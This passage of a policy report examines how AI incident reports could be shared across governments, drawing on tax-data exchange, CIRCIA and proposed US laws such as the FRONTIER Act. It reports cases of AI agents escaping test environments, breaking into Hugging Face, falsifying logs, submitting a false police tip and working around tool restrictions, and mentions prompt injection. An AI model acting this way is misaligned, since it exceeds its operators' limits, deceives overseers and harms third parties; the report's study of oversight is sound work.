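| Who decides on access | The home authority, within the terms of the agreement | The laws connected to the portal, which fix the recipients in advance |
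| Country with no reporting law | Can still receive reports | Has no claim to a report |
| If one receiving authority leaves | Its link ends and the others continue | The developer files with it separately, and the others continue |
| If the home authority or operator leaves | Partners lose reports from every developer in that country | The developer returns to filing separately, because its legal duties remain |

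An authority that does not trust the home government to send everything would prefer the portal, because no foreign official can hold back its copy. A home government that wants to keep military or commercial secrets in the country would prefer forwarding reports itself, because it can edit them first. These preferences conflict most sharply between rivals such as the United States and China, which are unlikely to connect their laws to one portal because each would have to let the other's law determine what its companies disclosed.

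A shared portal recovers better than forwarding when the operator leaves, because the developer still owes a report to each authority. Under forwarding, a foreign government may have given up its own reporting requirement in return for receiving copies, so it would need a right to demand local filing if the copies stopped.

The EU can build a portal relatively easily because one legislature makes the laws that the portal connects. No equivalent body exists for the whole world. Governments already share a technical channel for tax data, the Common Transmission System, but banks do not file through it. Even if all participating countries used a common form, such as the OECD's for AI incidents, a worldwide AI portal would need each of them to accept filings through a system it did not control.

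### When a report to one agency counts for another

Governments can also keep their reporting systems separate and agree that a report under one law satisfies another. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022, includes such an exception. Once the final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect, the act will require companies in sectors such as energy and health to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

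A company does not have to report an incident to CISA if it meets all these conditions:

- A law, regulation or contract already requires it to report the incident to another federal agency.
- That report contains substantially similar information and is due within a substantially similar time.
- CISA has an agreement with the other agency and a working way to receive the information from it.

The exception resembles a Model 1 agreement because the company can stop filing with CISA only if CISA will get the information from the other agency. Under CISA's proposed rule, published in April 2024, the agency would list its agreements publicly so that companies could check them. The act also requires federal agencies that receive reports of cyber incidents to share them with CISA within 24 hours.

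New York and California each have a clause that could accept a federal standard. New York's is closer to CIRCIA because the state would still get a copy of the report, though the company would have to send it.

Current AI laws would make CIRCIA's conditions hard to meet. A report due to California in 15 days could not replace one due to New York in 72 hours, and New York's deadline would be too late for the EU's two-day category unless officials treated a one-day difference as "substantially similar". In practice, the authority with the shortest deadline would have to receive the report first and share it with the others.

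The exception's weakness is that it requires CISA to compare each agency's rules with its own and negotiate an agreement. A company that wrongly thinks it qualifies may also miss the 72-hour deadline. The law gave CISA until October 2025 to finish its rule, but the agency moved its target to May 2026. At the original deadline, three and a half years after Congress passed the act, neither the reporting requirement nor the exception was in effect.

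### Three bills for a federal reporting duty

Congress could remove duplicate reporting within the United States by creating a federal reporting duty that overrides the states' duties. The tech industry favours one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that inconsistent state rules could be particularly costly for smaller businesses.

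That argument is weak for incident reporting, because small businesses rarely train models large enough to fall under the frontier laws. The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what a few incident reports would cost.

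House members published three proposals in the summer of 2026 that would require reports to the Commerce Department:

| | Great American AI Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and date | Discussion draft, 4 June | Bill, 25 June | Bill, 23 July |
| Recipient | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
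| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 7 days | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if life is at risk |
| Effect on state laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | None reported | Blocks new duties on incident reporting, transparency and audits, with no end date |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its incident deadlines matched California's, and its definition of an incident did not require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers. The 269-page draft also covered subjects from cybersecurity to teacher training. Its sponsors split it into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act.

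Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act as a standalone bill because he thought a narrower proposal could win bipartisan support faster, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The bill would require companies to report models that try to evade human oversight, unauthorised access to model weights, and certain chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours.

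Moran's bill would not by itself remove any state filing, but it could give states a federal standard to designate in place of their own. On deadlines alone, California could accept a seven-day rule because its own limit is 15 days, but New York could not because it gives companies only 72 hours.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the three on who would receive reports. It uses the same computing threshold as California's law and applies regardless of revenue. The 72 hours begin when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

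The bill's definition is broader than the states'. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model both count even if nobody suffers harm. The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that escape a test and attack another company would seem to qualify. If they do, the bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in by 23 July, three days after it found that its agents were probably responsible. The sponsors introduced the bill that same day.

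The bill also counts deception that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". This narrower exception would help critics of California's decision, because OpenAI's agents falsified their logs during a test of hacking skill rather than deception.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and the Under Secretary would decide how to send them securely. Those who received reports could also sue a developer for up to $1 million for each day of a violation, although their case would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same conduct. A state would lose its own reporting form but keep the information and some power to enforce the reporting duty, which addresses much of the case for filing directly with each US state.

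The reporting clauses do not mention foreign governments, and the Under Secretary would have to restrict access to people with a specific need to know. Sending reports to the EU would therefore probably require another clause or an international agreement. The bill would still create the federal home authority needed to forward reports.

To see what the bill would save in the 2027 example, assume that the Commerce report satisfies the Super Intelligence Force and that all three state reports disappear. The company would still have to notify Commerce, a law enforcement agency, the AI Office and its investors:

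| Arrangement | Filings under current foreign laws | Filings if five more countries require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Current American laws | 7 | 12 |
| One federal law that replaces state reports | 4 | 9 |
| The same law, with reports forwarded abroad | 3 | 3 |

The federal law is the better way to cut the company's current workload, but it becomes less adequate as more countries require reports. The two measures work well together because the federal law removes duplicate reporting in the United States and the other measure removes it abroad.

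### What happens to the state laws

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the kind the clause targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing duties would survive. States could still enforce general laws, rules for businesses and people using AI systems, protections for minors, and rules on their own purchases of AI.

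Critics worry that state laws could end before a federal system works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal proposal, warned that enacting preemption first could leave such a gap. The July text has the same problem. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the reporting system but does not delay preemption. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states could lose their reporting powers that day, while developers might have no federal office to report to until 28 August. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal system opened.

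On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a larger proposed change, which would make the federal law a floor so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that the full text was still unpublished.

A floor would keep the states as a backstop, but it might also keep the duplicate filings. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. New York could cite its maximum penalty of $3 million for later violations, and a developer could reply that the federal bill allows $1 million a day, or $10 million for a report ten days late. Depending on the answers, the company in the 2027 example could have to make anywhere from four filings to the present seven.

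The bill has not yet reached a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It also reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

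*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That makes the floor version more likely than the July text. But President Trump could veto either one, and he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

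## Whether one definition, one form and one deadline can serve every government

Filing with a home government that forwards the report, using a shared portal and adopting a single law all require governments to agree on which events companies must report, what a report should contain and how soon it is due. Tax officials had an easier task, because a bank account clearly exists and the bank already has its details on record. An AI incident is recorded only after someone notices it, judges it serious enough and describes it, often while engineers are still trying to stop it.

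### Two ways to define an incident

The OECD, which wrote the CRS, published definitions for AI incidents in 2024. It defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's definition of a serious incident is close to the one in the EU's AI Act.

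The American guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident by the AI's behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and it uses the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. An "SI control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator placed on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. It can happen in development, testing or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

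These definitions cover different events. A hiring program that works as its operator intended but unlawfully rejects older applicants has caused an OECD incident, yet no agent has escaped control. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and then does nothing harmful has caused a control incident, but at most an OECD hazard.

The American definition also depends on who was behind the agent's actions. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them (a "prompt injection"), the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the attack does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reads the test as whether the agent departed from its mandate. A government with a damaged power station would want a report whether the agent had departed from its mandate or followed a criminal's instructions.

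Each operator also sets its own limits on what its agents may do, so two companies' agents could do the same thing and only the company with stricter rules would have an incident to report. The agencies count "implicit" limits as well as written ones, which helps, but a company must then decide which limits it had implied.

On a plain reading of each text, five events would count as follows:

| Event | OECD terms | US agencies' guidance | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
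|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model sends police a false tip about a murder, and their spam filter stops it | Hazard at most | Arguably a control incident | No | No |
| A model submits 20 visa applications on a live government website | Hazard at most | Control incident | No | Probably not |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Probably an incident | Control incident | No | Yes |
| A criminal's hidden instructions make an agent destroy $50 million of factory equipment in France | Serious incident | Cybersecurity incident | No | Yes |
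| The 2027 example, with the German network and the New York hospital | Serious incident | Control incident | Yes | Yes |

Only the last event is clearly reportable or covered in every column.

### Which parts of a report fit into boxes

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, including a title, a description and the type of harm. Other criteria cover the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task it was performing. The framework is voluntary, so no government has to accept a report in this form. The short list of mandatory criteria makes sense for a first notice, when the developer may know little else.

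Many fields could be as uniform as those in a bank's file. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted show how far standard fields go:

| Field | Format | Visa case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name or registration number | Anthropic |
| Dates of the event | Date | One application in May, 19 in August |
| Date of discovery | Date | Late September, according to the White House |
| Countries affected | Country code | United States |
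| Setting | Training, testing, internal use or public use | Testing |
| Source | The model itself, an attacker or human error | The model itself |
| People injured | Number | None |
| Still happening | Yes or no | No |
| What happened | Free text | The model left the practice environment and used the live site |
| Why the controls failed | Free text | Needs an investigation |
| What other companies should check | Free text | Whether agents under test can reach live government forms |

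The date of discovery comes from a White House statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, which covered several incidents together.

Standard fields are easy to translate and let officials sort reports by computer. CISA recently revised its cyber incident form, removing duplicate questions and using standard terms so that analysts could compare reports and spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). But the free-text entries contain most of what another government would act on. A Japanese official who learned only that a model under test had affected one country and injured nobody would not know what to look for.

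Even some of the form's boxes require judgement. NIST and its partners advise companies to set up severity scores for incidents, but list common scores as future work. Until a shared scale exists, one company's "severity 3" may be another's "severity 5", so a receiving authority would need the incident's description to interpret the number.

The developer's identity can also be harder to establish than the table suggests. A bank knows whose money it holds, but Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before anyone had worked out whose agents were responsible. In September 2026, GovAI recommended requiring more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator.

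NIST held a workshop in May 2026 for more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and published the findings in November as *Workshop on SI Incident Management*. Participants wanted common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI incident, because a system can give different outputs under similar conditions. A developer with incomplete logs may therefore never be able to correct its first report, whereas a bank can correct an error in its file by looking up the account again.

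### Whose threshold decides

Suppose a criminal's hidden instructions make an American company's AI agent destroy the $50 million of French factory equipment in the earlier table, without hurting anyone. The EU code requires the company to tell the AI Office, but California's law requires no report because the loss is far below $1 billion.

If the company files only at home, and home law alone decides what it must file, the home authority is not told about the French incident and has nothing to forward. EU rules cover three of the five events in the table, but an American home authority using California's definition would forward only one of those three. Under the FRONTIER Act's broader definition, it would probably forward the Hugging Face break-in too, but not the factory incident.

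The tax systems avoid this problem because a bank's home country takes its reporting threshold from an international rule. A French bank must report a German resident's €300 account under the CRS even if French officials think the sum is trivial. The FATCA agreements also set their own thresholds.

With forwarding, a recipient misses reports only when the home country's threshold is higher than its own. A French developer subject to EU rules would report the factory incident at home, and the AI Office could send the report to Washington, where at worst officials would not need it. Unfortunately, several of the leading developers are in the United States, so most reports would be forwarded from there, the direction in which the gap between thresholds is widest.

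One solution is to make developers report at home any event that is reportable in any linked country. That would close the gap, but the company's lawyers would have to check every country's definition, which is probably most of the work that home filing is supposed to save. A better solution is to list the reportable events in the agreement itself and have each member copy the list into its law as a minimum. The OECD's definition of a serious incident is a reasonable starting point because EU law is already close to it. To cover the Hugging Face break-in reliably, the list would also have to include loss of control, whether or not harm follows.

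The CRS could set its threshold for individuals at zero because reporting one more account costs a bank almost nothing once it has the software. Each AI incident report takes engineers' time, so countries will disagree about how low to set a common minimum. The United States might reject a list that made its companies report $50 million of property damage, and the EU would gain little from a list that left such damage out. If they could not agree, the EU would have good reason to keep requiring direct reports of the incidents the common list omitted, and developers would again have to check two definitions.

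### Near misses

A lower threshold could include events that harmed nobody. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. With enough near-miss reports, officials could see which controls fail most often, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Serious AI accidents are still too rare to provide this evidence.

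The first of GovAI's seven recommendations concerns near misses. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and officials would check that they carried them out and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. In the United States, the voluntary October guidance calls for companies to share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, beyond what the law requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

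The main objection is the volume of reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the unintended actions the company disclosed in October into four categories. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that needed a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. The company judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". An official in Singapore who was woken at night by alerts about cases like these would soon stop reading them.

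A duty to report near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them, since a company cannot report what it has not found. Without some legal protection, the most careful developer would file the most reports and so look the most dangerous. GovAI proposes piloting a "safe harbour" that would give such protection to companies that report early and candidly.

Both problems are smaller if near misses are reported separately from emergencies. A developer could send its home authority a file of near misses every three months, in standard fields with a short description of each, and the authority could forward the file to every partner. Nobody would need it within hours. The tax systems fit this part of AI reporting best, because it is a regular file of many similar records that become useful when officials compare them.

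### An alert within hours and a report within weeks

Tax data can be 20 months old when they arrive. A record of interest that a French bank paid in January 2025, for example, may not reach the receiving authority until September 2026. On the same timetable, governments abroad might not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until 30 September 2027. AI laws instead give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to make a first report.

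No single deadline suits every purpose. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that attempts to harmonise reporting will fail until governments work out which decisions they want the information for, because those decisions determine both the deadline and the fields. His evidence comes from the United States, where the federal government counted 22 agencies that required cyber incident reports, using 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three accepted another agency's form. If agencies within one government could not agree on a form, a single worldwide form for every purpose is unlikely to work.

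Healey's test is useful for AI incidents. The operator of an electricity network needs to know within hours how to recognise an agent and shut it out. A regulator considering a fine needs logs and evidence of what managers knew, but can wait weeks for them. Researchers looking for patterns need many comparable records, but can wait months.

Developers also cannot supply all this at once. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand the cause of an AI failure. A full report due in 72 hours would contain guesses, and one delayed until the cause was clear would come too late to serve as a warning. American cyber law deals with this by splitting the report, and under the pending CIRCIA rule a company would supplement its first report when it learned more. As of 1 October the rule was under White House review, and National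 Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

An agreement on AI incidents could divide reporting in a similar way:

| | Urgent alert | Full report | Near-miss file |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer files | Within 24 hours of discovery | Within 60 days of the incident's end, with updates before then | Every three months |
| Contents | Standard fields and a few sentences on how to recognise and stop the problem | Cause, failed controls, evidence and repairs, mostly in free text | Standard fields and a short description of each event |
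| Main readers | Emergency teams and operators of vulnerable systems | Regulators and investigators | Researchers and standards bodies |
| Suitability for a common form | Good | Limited to headings | Good |

A common deadline matters most for the alert, and members would have to accept the shortest one any of them insisted on. Healey mentions an Indian rule that requires notice of cyber incidents within six hours. If India wanted the same for AI, a channel that gave the developer 24 hours and the home authority another 24 would be far too slow, and the Indian government would reasonably ask for a direct call. The full report doesn't have this problem, because a week more or less rarely matters, and members could keep the EU's 60 days.

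Early alerts will sometimes be wrong. A developer may blame its own model for a human hacker's work, or name the wrong country. Governments would have to treat the first notice as provisional and not punish honest mistakes in it, or companies would spend all the time before the deadline checking the wording.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

All these deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to suspect one. In one 2026 case, most of the delay came before that point.

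At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police site's filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

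Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company took 72 days to find the incident and nine more to report it, so detection took up almost 90% of the 81-day delay.

A strict deadline would have made little difference. If New York's 72-hour rule had covered the event and the clock had started on 28 September, the police would have heard by 1 October, 75 days after the tip. With 24 hours for the company to report to its home authority and 24 more for the authority to forward the report, a foreign police force would have heard by 30 September, after 74 days. Direct filing within 24 hours would have taken 73 days, one day less than forwarding.

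This was a minor incident involving one of Anthropic's smaller models, and developers presumably watch their most capable models more closely. But long delays also occur in more serious cases. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts 84 days before OpenAI told Australia about an incident there. Parnes is an executive at a security company that has an interest in selling faster detection, though the Philadelphia dates come from the police.

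An agreement could shorten the first delay by setting a deadline for developers to review the logs of any test that can reach the open internet. With a 14-day limit, Anthropic would have had to find the tip by 1 August. Even if it had taken nine more days to tell the police, they would have known by 10 August, after 23 days instead of 81. The rule would work only if companies kept the logs, which is one reason to adopt GovAI's recommendation on preserving data.

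Victims can sometimes raise the alarm sooner, as Hugging Face did, and the October guidance advises developers to set up channels for receiving victims' reports. Such channels would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the model had left the name and contact fields blank and the police did not know they had anything to report.

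## Whether reports can cross borders lawfully and stay confidential

After a developer reports an incident to its home authority, the authority still needs a legal basis for sending the report abroad, and the developer needs some assurance about who will read it there. Tax authorities deal with both problems every year. One serious breach and a series of lawsuits have tested their safeguards.

### Secrecy, use limits and the right to suspend

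Most CRS exchanges rest on a multilateral convention that requires the data to be kept secret. According to International Tax Review's *Bulgaria*, the receiving country must protect the data as it does information collected under its own law. If the data are personal, it must also guard against breaches of the sending country's law.

A *use limitation* restricts what the recipient may do with the data. The FATCA template, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC*, allows the data to be used only for tax purposes. The IRS can compare the Lyon teacher's bank interest with her American tax return, but it may not give her address to another agency for an unrelated investigation.

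The template also required each competent authority to confirm in writing that its counterpart could keep the data confidential and run a reliable exchange. Normally neither side had to send anything until both had confirmed. But if only the American confirmation was missing, the partner country had to start sending anyway, so it could be supplying data before it received any.

Under the CRS, the Global Forum checks tax authorities' data security on behalf of all members. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) describes two stages. Assessors examine an authority's data security before it may receive data, and examine its systems again once they are in use. Some countries had to carry out a plan to fix weaknesses before they could receive data.

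A country that fails the confidentiality check may still have to send data. In 2019 Switzerland exchanged data with 75 countries but sent nothing to 12 of them. Some of the 12, including Belize, Costa Rica and Romania, did not yet meet the confidentiality requirements, according to the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 75 countries on around 3.1 million financial accounts* (2019).

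Governments can also stop sending information later. Since 2021 the Swiss *Federal Act on the International Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2015) has required officials to suspend exchange without cabinet approval if a partner falls short of the OECD's confidentiality and security requirements. The convention also lets a country refuse an exchange that would conflict with its public policy. Switzerland used that clause to stop sending tax information to Russia in September 2022, as EU members, the United States, Canada and Britain had done (Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance, *Switzerland suspends exchange of tax-related information with Russia*, 2022).

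A use limitation protects shared data only to the extent that the recipient follows its own law. In 2025 the IRS gave US immigration authorities 47,289 taxpayers' addresses. A federal appeals court held in September 2026 that this was unlawful, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The law required the immigration agency to supply an address for each person it asked about, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field.

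The case concerned the IRS's domestic records. But if foreign data get the same protection, the lapse gives partner governments reason to worry. The courts stopped the practice only after the IRS had disclosed the addresses.

Individuals have had little success in blocking transfers by arguing that the recipient can't be trusted. In December 2025 the High Court in London dismissed a wealthy taxpayer's challenge to a decision by HMRC, the British tax authority, to send details of his finances to Spain. He had argued that HMRC wrongly assumed the Spanish authorities were acting honestly, according to 11KBW's *Rupert Paines and Rita Dias successful in data transfer JR*.

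### The theft at Bulgaria's tax agency

On 15 July 2019 Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency discovered that hackers had stolen part of its databases and that the data were circulating online. The leak covered about four million living and 1.1 million dead Bulgarians, according to Tax Notes. It included data that other countries had sent under the CRS and under EU tax rules. The head of the Global Forum's staff said it was the first breach of CRS data.

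After the leak, the Global Forum suspended every member's duty to send data to Bulgaria and sent security experts to the agency. Belgium immediately halted all automatic exchange with Bulgaria, and Germany stopped sending income tax and VAT data. Canada said the leak had affected a small number of people with accounts in Canada or Bulgaria and ties to the other country.

Switzerland had first exchanged data with Bulgaria the year before. Its cabinet approved a suspension on 20 September, 67 days after the discovery and days before the next file was due, according to the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019). Switzerland would send Bulgaria no more data until the Global Forum had approved Bulgaria's repairs. Bulgaria kept sending data to Switzerland, and was one of 12 countries that did so that year without receiving any in return.

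Bulgaria's data protection regulator fined the tax agency about €2.5 million, and the agency appealed, according to BNR's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures*. A later OECD peer review found that Bulgaria fully met expectations for receiving information.

The response was orderly, and other countries kept exchanging data with each other. But the suspension protected only future files, and nobody could recover the data already online. The agency had also gone through a system meant to check security before data flowed. The thieves took the data from the recipient's storage, not from the Common Transmission System that carries files between governments.

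In a Tax Notes interview, tax lawyer John Harrington questioned how much data governments collect. He said tax agencies gather a great deal that they don't know how to use but hackers do. This is also a reason not to send every AI incident report in full to every member of a network, since each extra copy is another that hackers could steal.

### The Belgian case against FATCA transfers

"Accidental Americans" are US citizens, usually because they were born in the United States, who have spent their lives elsewhere. Many learn only from their bank that the United States expects them to file tax returns. Their associations have brought most of the privacy challenges to FATCA.

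In December 2020 a Belgian association and one of its members asked the country's data protection authority to stop the finance ministry from sending their data to the IRS and to order the erasure of data already sent. The authority agreed in May 2023 and prohibited the transfers. A Brussels court suspended that decision within weeks and annulled it in December 2023 because the authority had not given sufficient reasons. In April 2025 a new panel of the authority again found the transfers unlawful.

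Much of the dispute concerns Article 96 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which keeps in force international agreements that member states made before 24 May 2016, provided that they complied with the EU law of the time. Belgium made its FATCA agreement in 2014, so the ministry claimed this protection. The authority held that the ministry had to prove compliance and had failed to do so. It objected that FATCA selects people by nationality and sends their data in bulk, without safeguards to keep the transfers necessary and proportionate (Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers*).

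Without Article 96, the transfers had to meet the GDPR's ordinary rules for sending data outside the EU. The authority accepted that an agreement between governments could meet them if it contained adequate safeguards, but found several missing from the FATCA agreement. The agreement requires data on people who pose no particular risk of tax fraud, sets no date by which the IRS must delete the data, and gives people no enforceable right to see or correct what the IRS holds. The GDPR also allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest, but the authority ruled that this exception could not cover a large transfer repeated every year.

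Belgian law exempts public bodies from data protection fines. The Belgian Data Protection Authority reprimanded the ministry and gave it a year to bring the transfers into line with the GDPR. The ministry appealed again, and in December 2025 the court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (Belgian Data Protection Authority, *FATCA*, 2025).

The questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) concern the foundations of the agreement. The Belgian judges ask whether a government may send data on all of another country's nationals without first identifying the accounts that pose a risk of tax avoidance. They ask whether the lack of effective reciprocity matters, a difficult question for a system in which the United States sends less data than it receives. They also ask whether a government that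 has not tried to renegotiate an unlawful agreement may still rely on Article 96.

The Court had issued no ruling by early December 2026, almost six years after the original complaint. The accidental Americans have meanwhile tried other routes. By February, an online tool had produced 27 letters demanding that the Belgian ministry erase a person's data (The Brussels Times, *Sharing tax records with US*). In October, the leader of one group asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to confirm its limits on large, systematic transfers. He feared that draft EU legislation might imply that those limits no longer applied to tax data (Pinner, 2026, *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*).

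Elsewhere in the EU, most authorities have accepted the Article 96 argument, according to Freshfields:

| Country | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | Data protection authority, then the Council of State in January 2024 | Transfers upheld under Article 96 |
| Luxembourg | Administrative Court, December 2024 | Transfers upheld under Article 96 |
| Germany | Federal data protection commissioner | No enforcement, because the agreement "remains in force under Article 96" |
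| Slovakia | Data protection authority, 2021 | Non-binding opinion that the agreement breaches the GDPR |

None of these courts has agreed with the Belgian authority. If the Court of Justice sides with it, EU governments might have to renegotiate their agreements with the United States. According to Mondaq's *EU Court Of Justice To Examine GDPR Compliance Of FATCA-Related Bank Data*, the agreements might also cease to have effect, which would put European banks directly under the US rules. The banks would then face the same conflict between American and domestic law that the agreements were written to end.

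### The British case that never reached the privacy question

Jenny Webster, a former US citizen, sued HMRC for sending her data to the IRS between 2016 and 2020. She argued that American law protected the data less well than British law, and that the transfers were disproportionate to FATCA's aims. Milford, Paines and Taunton (2024), the barristers who acted for HMRC, describe what followed.

Webster limited her claim to £50,000, but an undisclosed funder was paying legal fees many times larger. HMRC argued that the claim was an abuse of process because it was really an attack on the whole FATCA system and belonged in judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions. The court ordered her to name the funder. She repeatedly refused, and she did not know who it was herself. The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, noted HMRC's argument that the funder's identity could show the claim's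 "true" nature (Legal Futures' *Claimant “does not know” identity of funder backing her case*).

In March 2024 the judge refused to strike out HMRC's defence, and Webster dropped the case. Her lawyers, Mishcon de Reya, maintain in *FATCA complaint against HMRC* that the ruling on disclosure forced her to. No court decided whether the transfers were lawful. In *Tax Transparency and Data Privacy*, the law firm Katten saw some merit in her argument, because the system sends people's data whether or not they pose any real risk of tax evasion.

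Webster then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, which declined to investigate further. In June 2026, after she threatened to seek judicial review, the regulator withdrew its decision and promised to have someone else look at the complaint again, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Threat of judicial review leads ICO to withdraw decision on FATCA complaint* (2026).

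### What the privacy cases mean for AI reports

An AI agreement signed now could not rely on Article 96 of the GDPR, because it would come a decade after the article's cutoff date. European governments would have to comply with the GDPR in full whenever a report contained personal data, such as the names of patients or engineers.

In other respects the AI case is easier. An incident report follows from a specific event, whereas FATCA covers every American with a large enough account. Incident reports would also be occasional rather than yearly, so the public interest exception that the Belgian authority refused to apply to FATCA might well cover them. Most of the useful content is technical, and the home authority could remove names before sending it. The quarterly near-miss file would be a regular transfer, but it would not need names.

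Negotiators could also avoid the gaps that the Belgian authority found. One of the 13 questions lists possible safeguards, including time limits on keeping data, limits on passing them on, rights of access and correction, and effective remedies. An agreement that included these safeguards would be much harder to challenge than one that left them to national law.

### Secrets that have to be passed on

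An incident report could do damage that a bank record could not. It may reveal the weaknesses of a power network, or details of how a model works that a competitor would like to know. If the model helped someone design a weapon, the report might contain part of the design.

Tax secrecy rules would suit such a report poorly. A tax office can do its whole job without showing the data to anyone outside the tax system, but a warning about a dangerous AI agent is useful only if the receiving authority passes it on. In the 2027 example, the German authorities would have to tell network operators, many of them private companies, how to recognise the agent.

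The home authority would therefore need to send different parts of each report to different readers. The signs of an attack could go to any operator that might be a target. An account of the weakness that the agent exploited could go to a few named officials, after the affected system had been repaired unless they needed it sooner. A stolen report on a weakness loses most of its value once engineers have fixed the weakness, whereas a Bulgarian taxpayer's date of birth stays useful to a fraudster for life.

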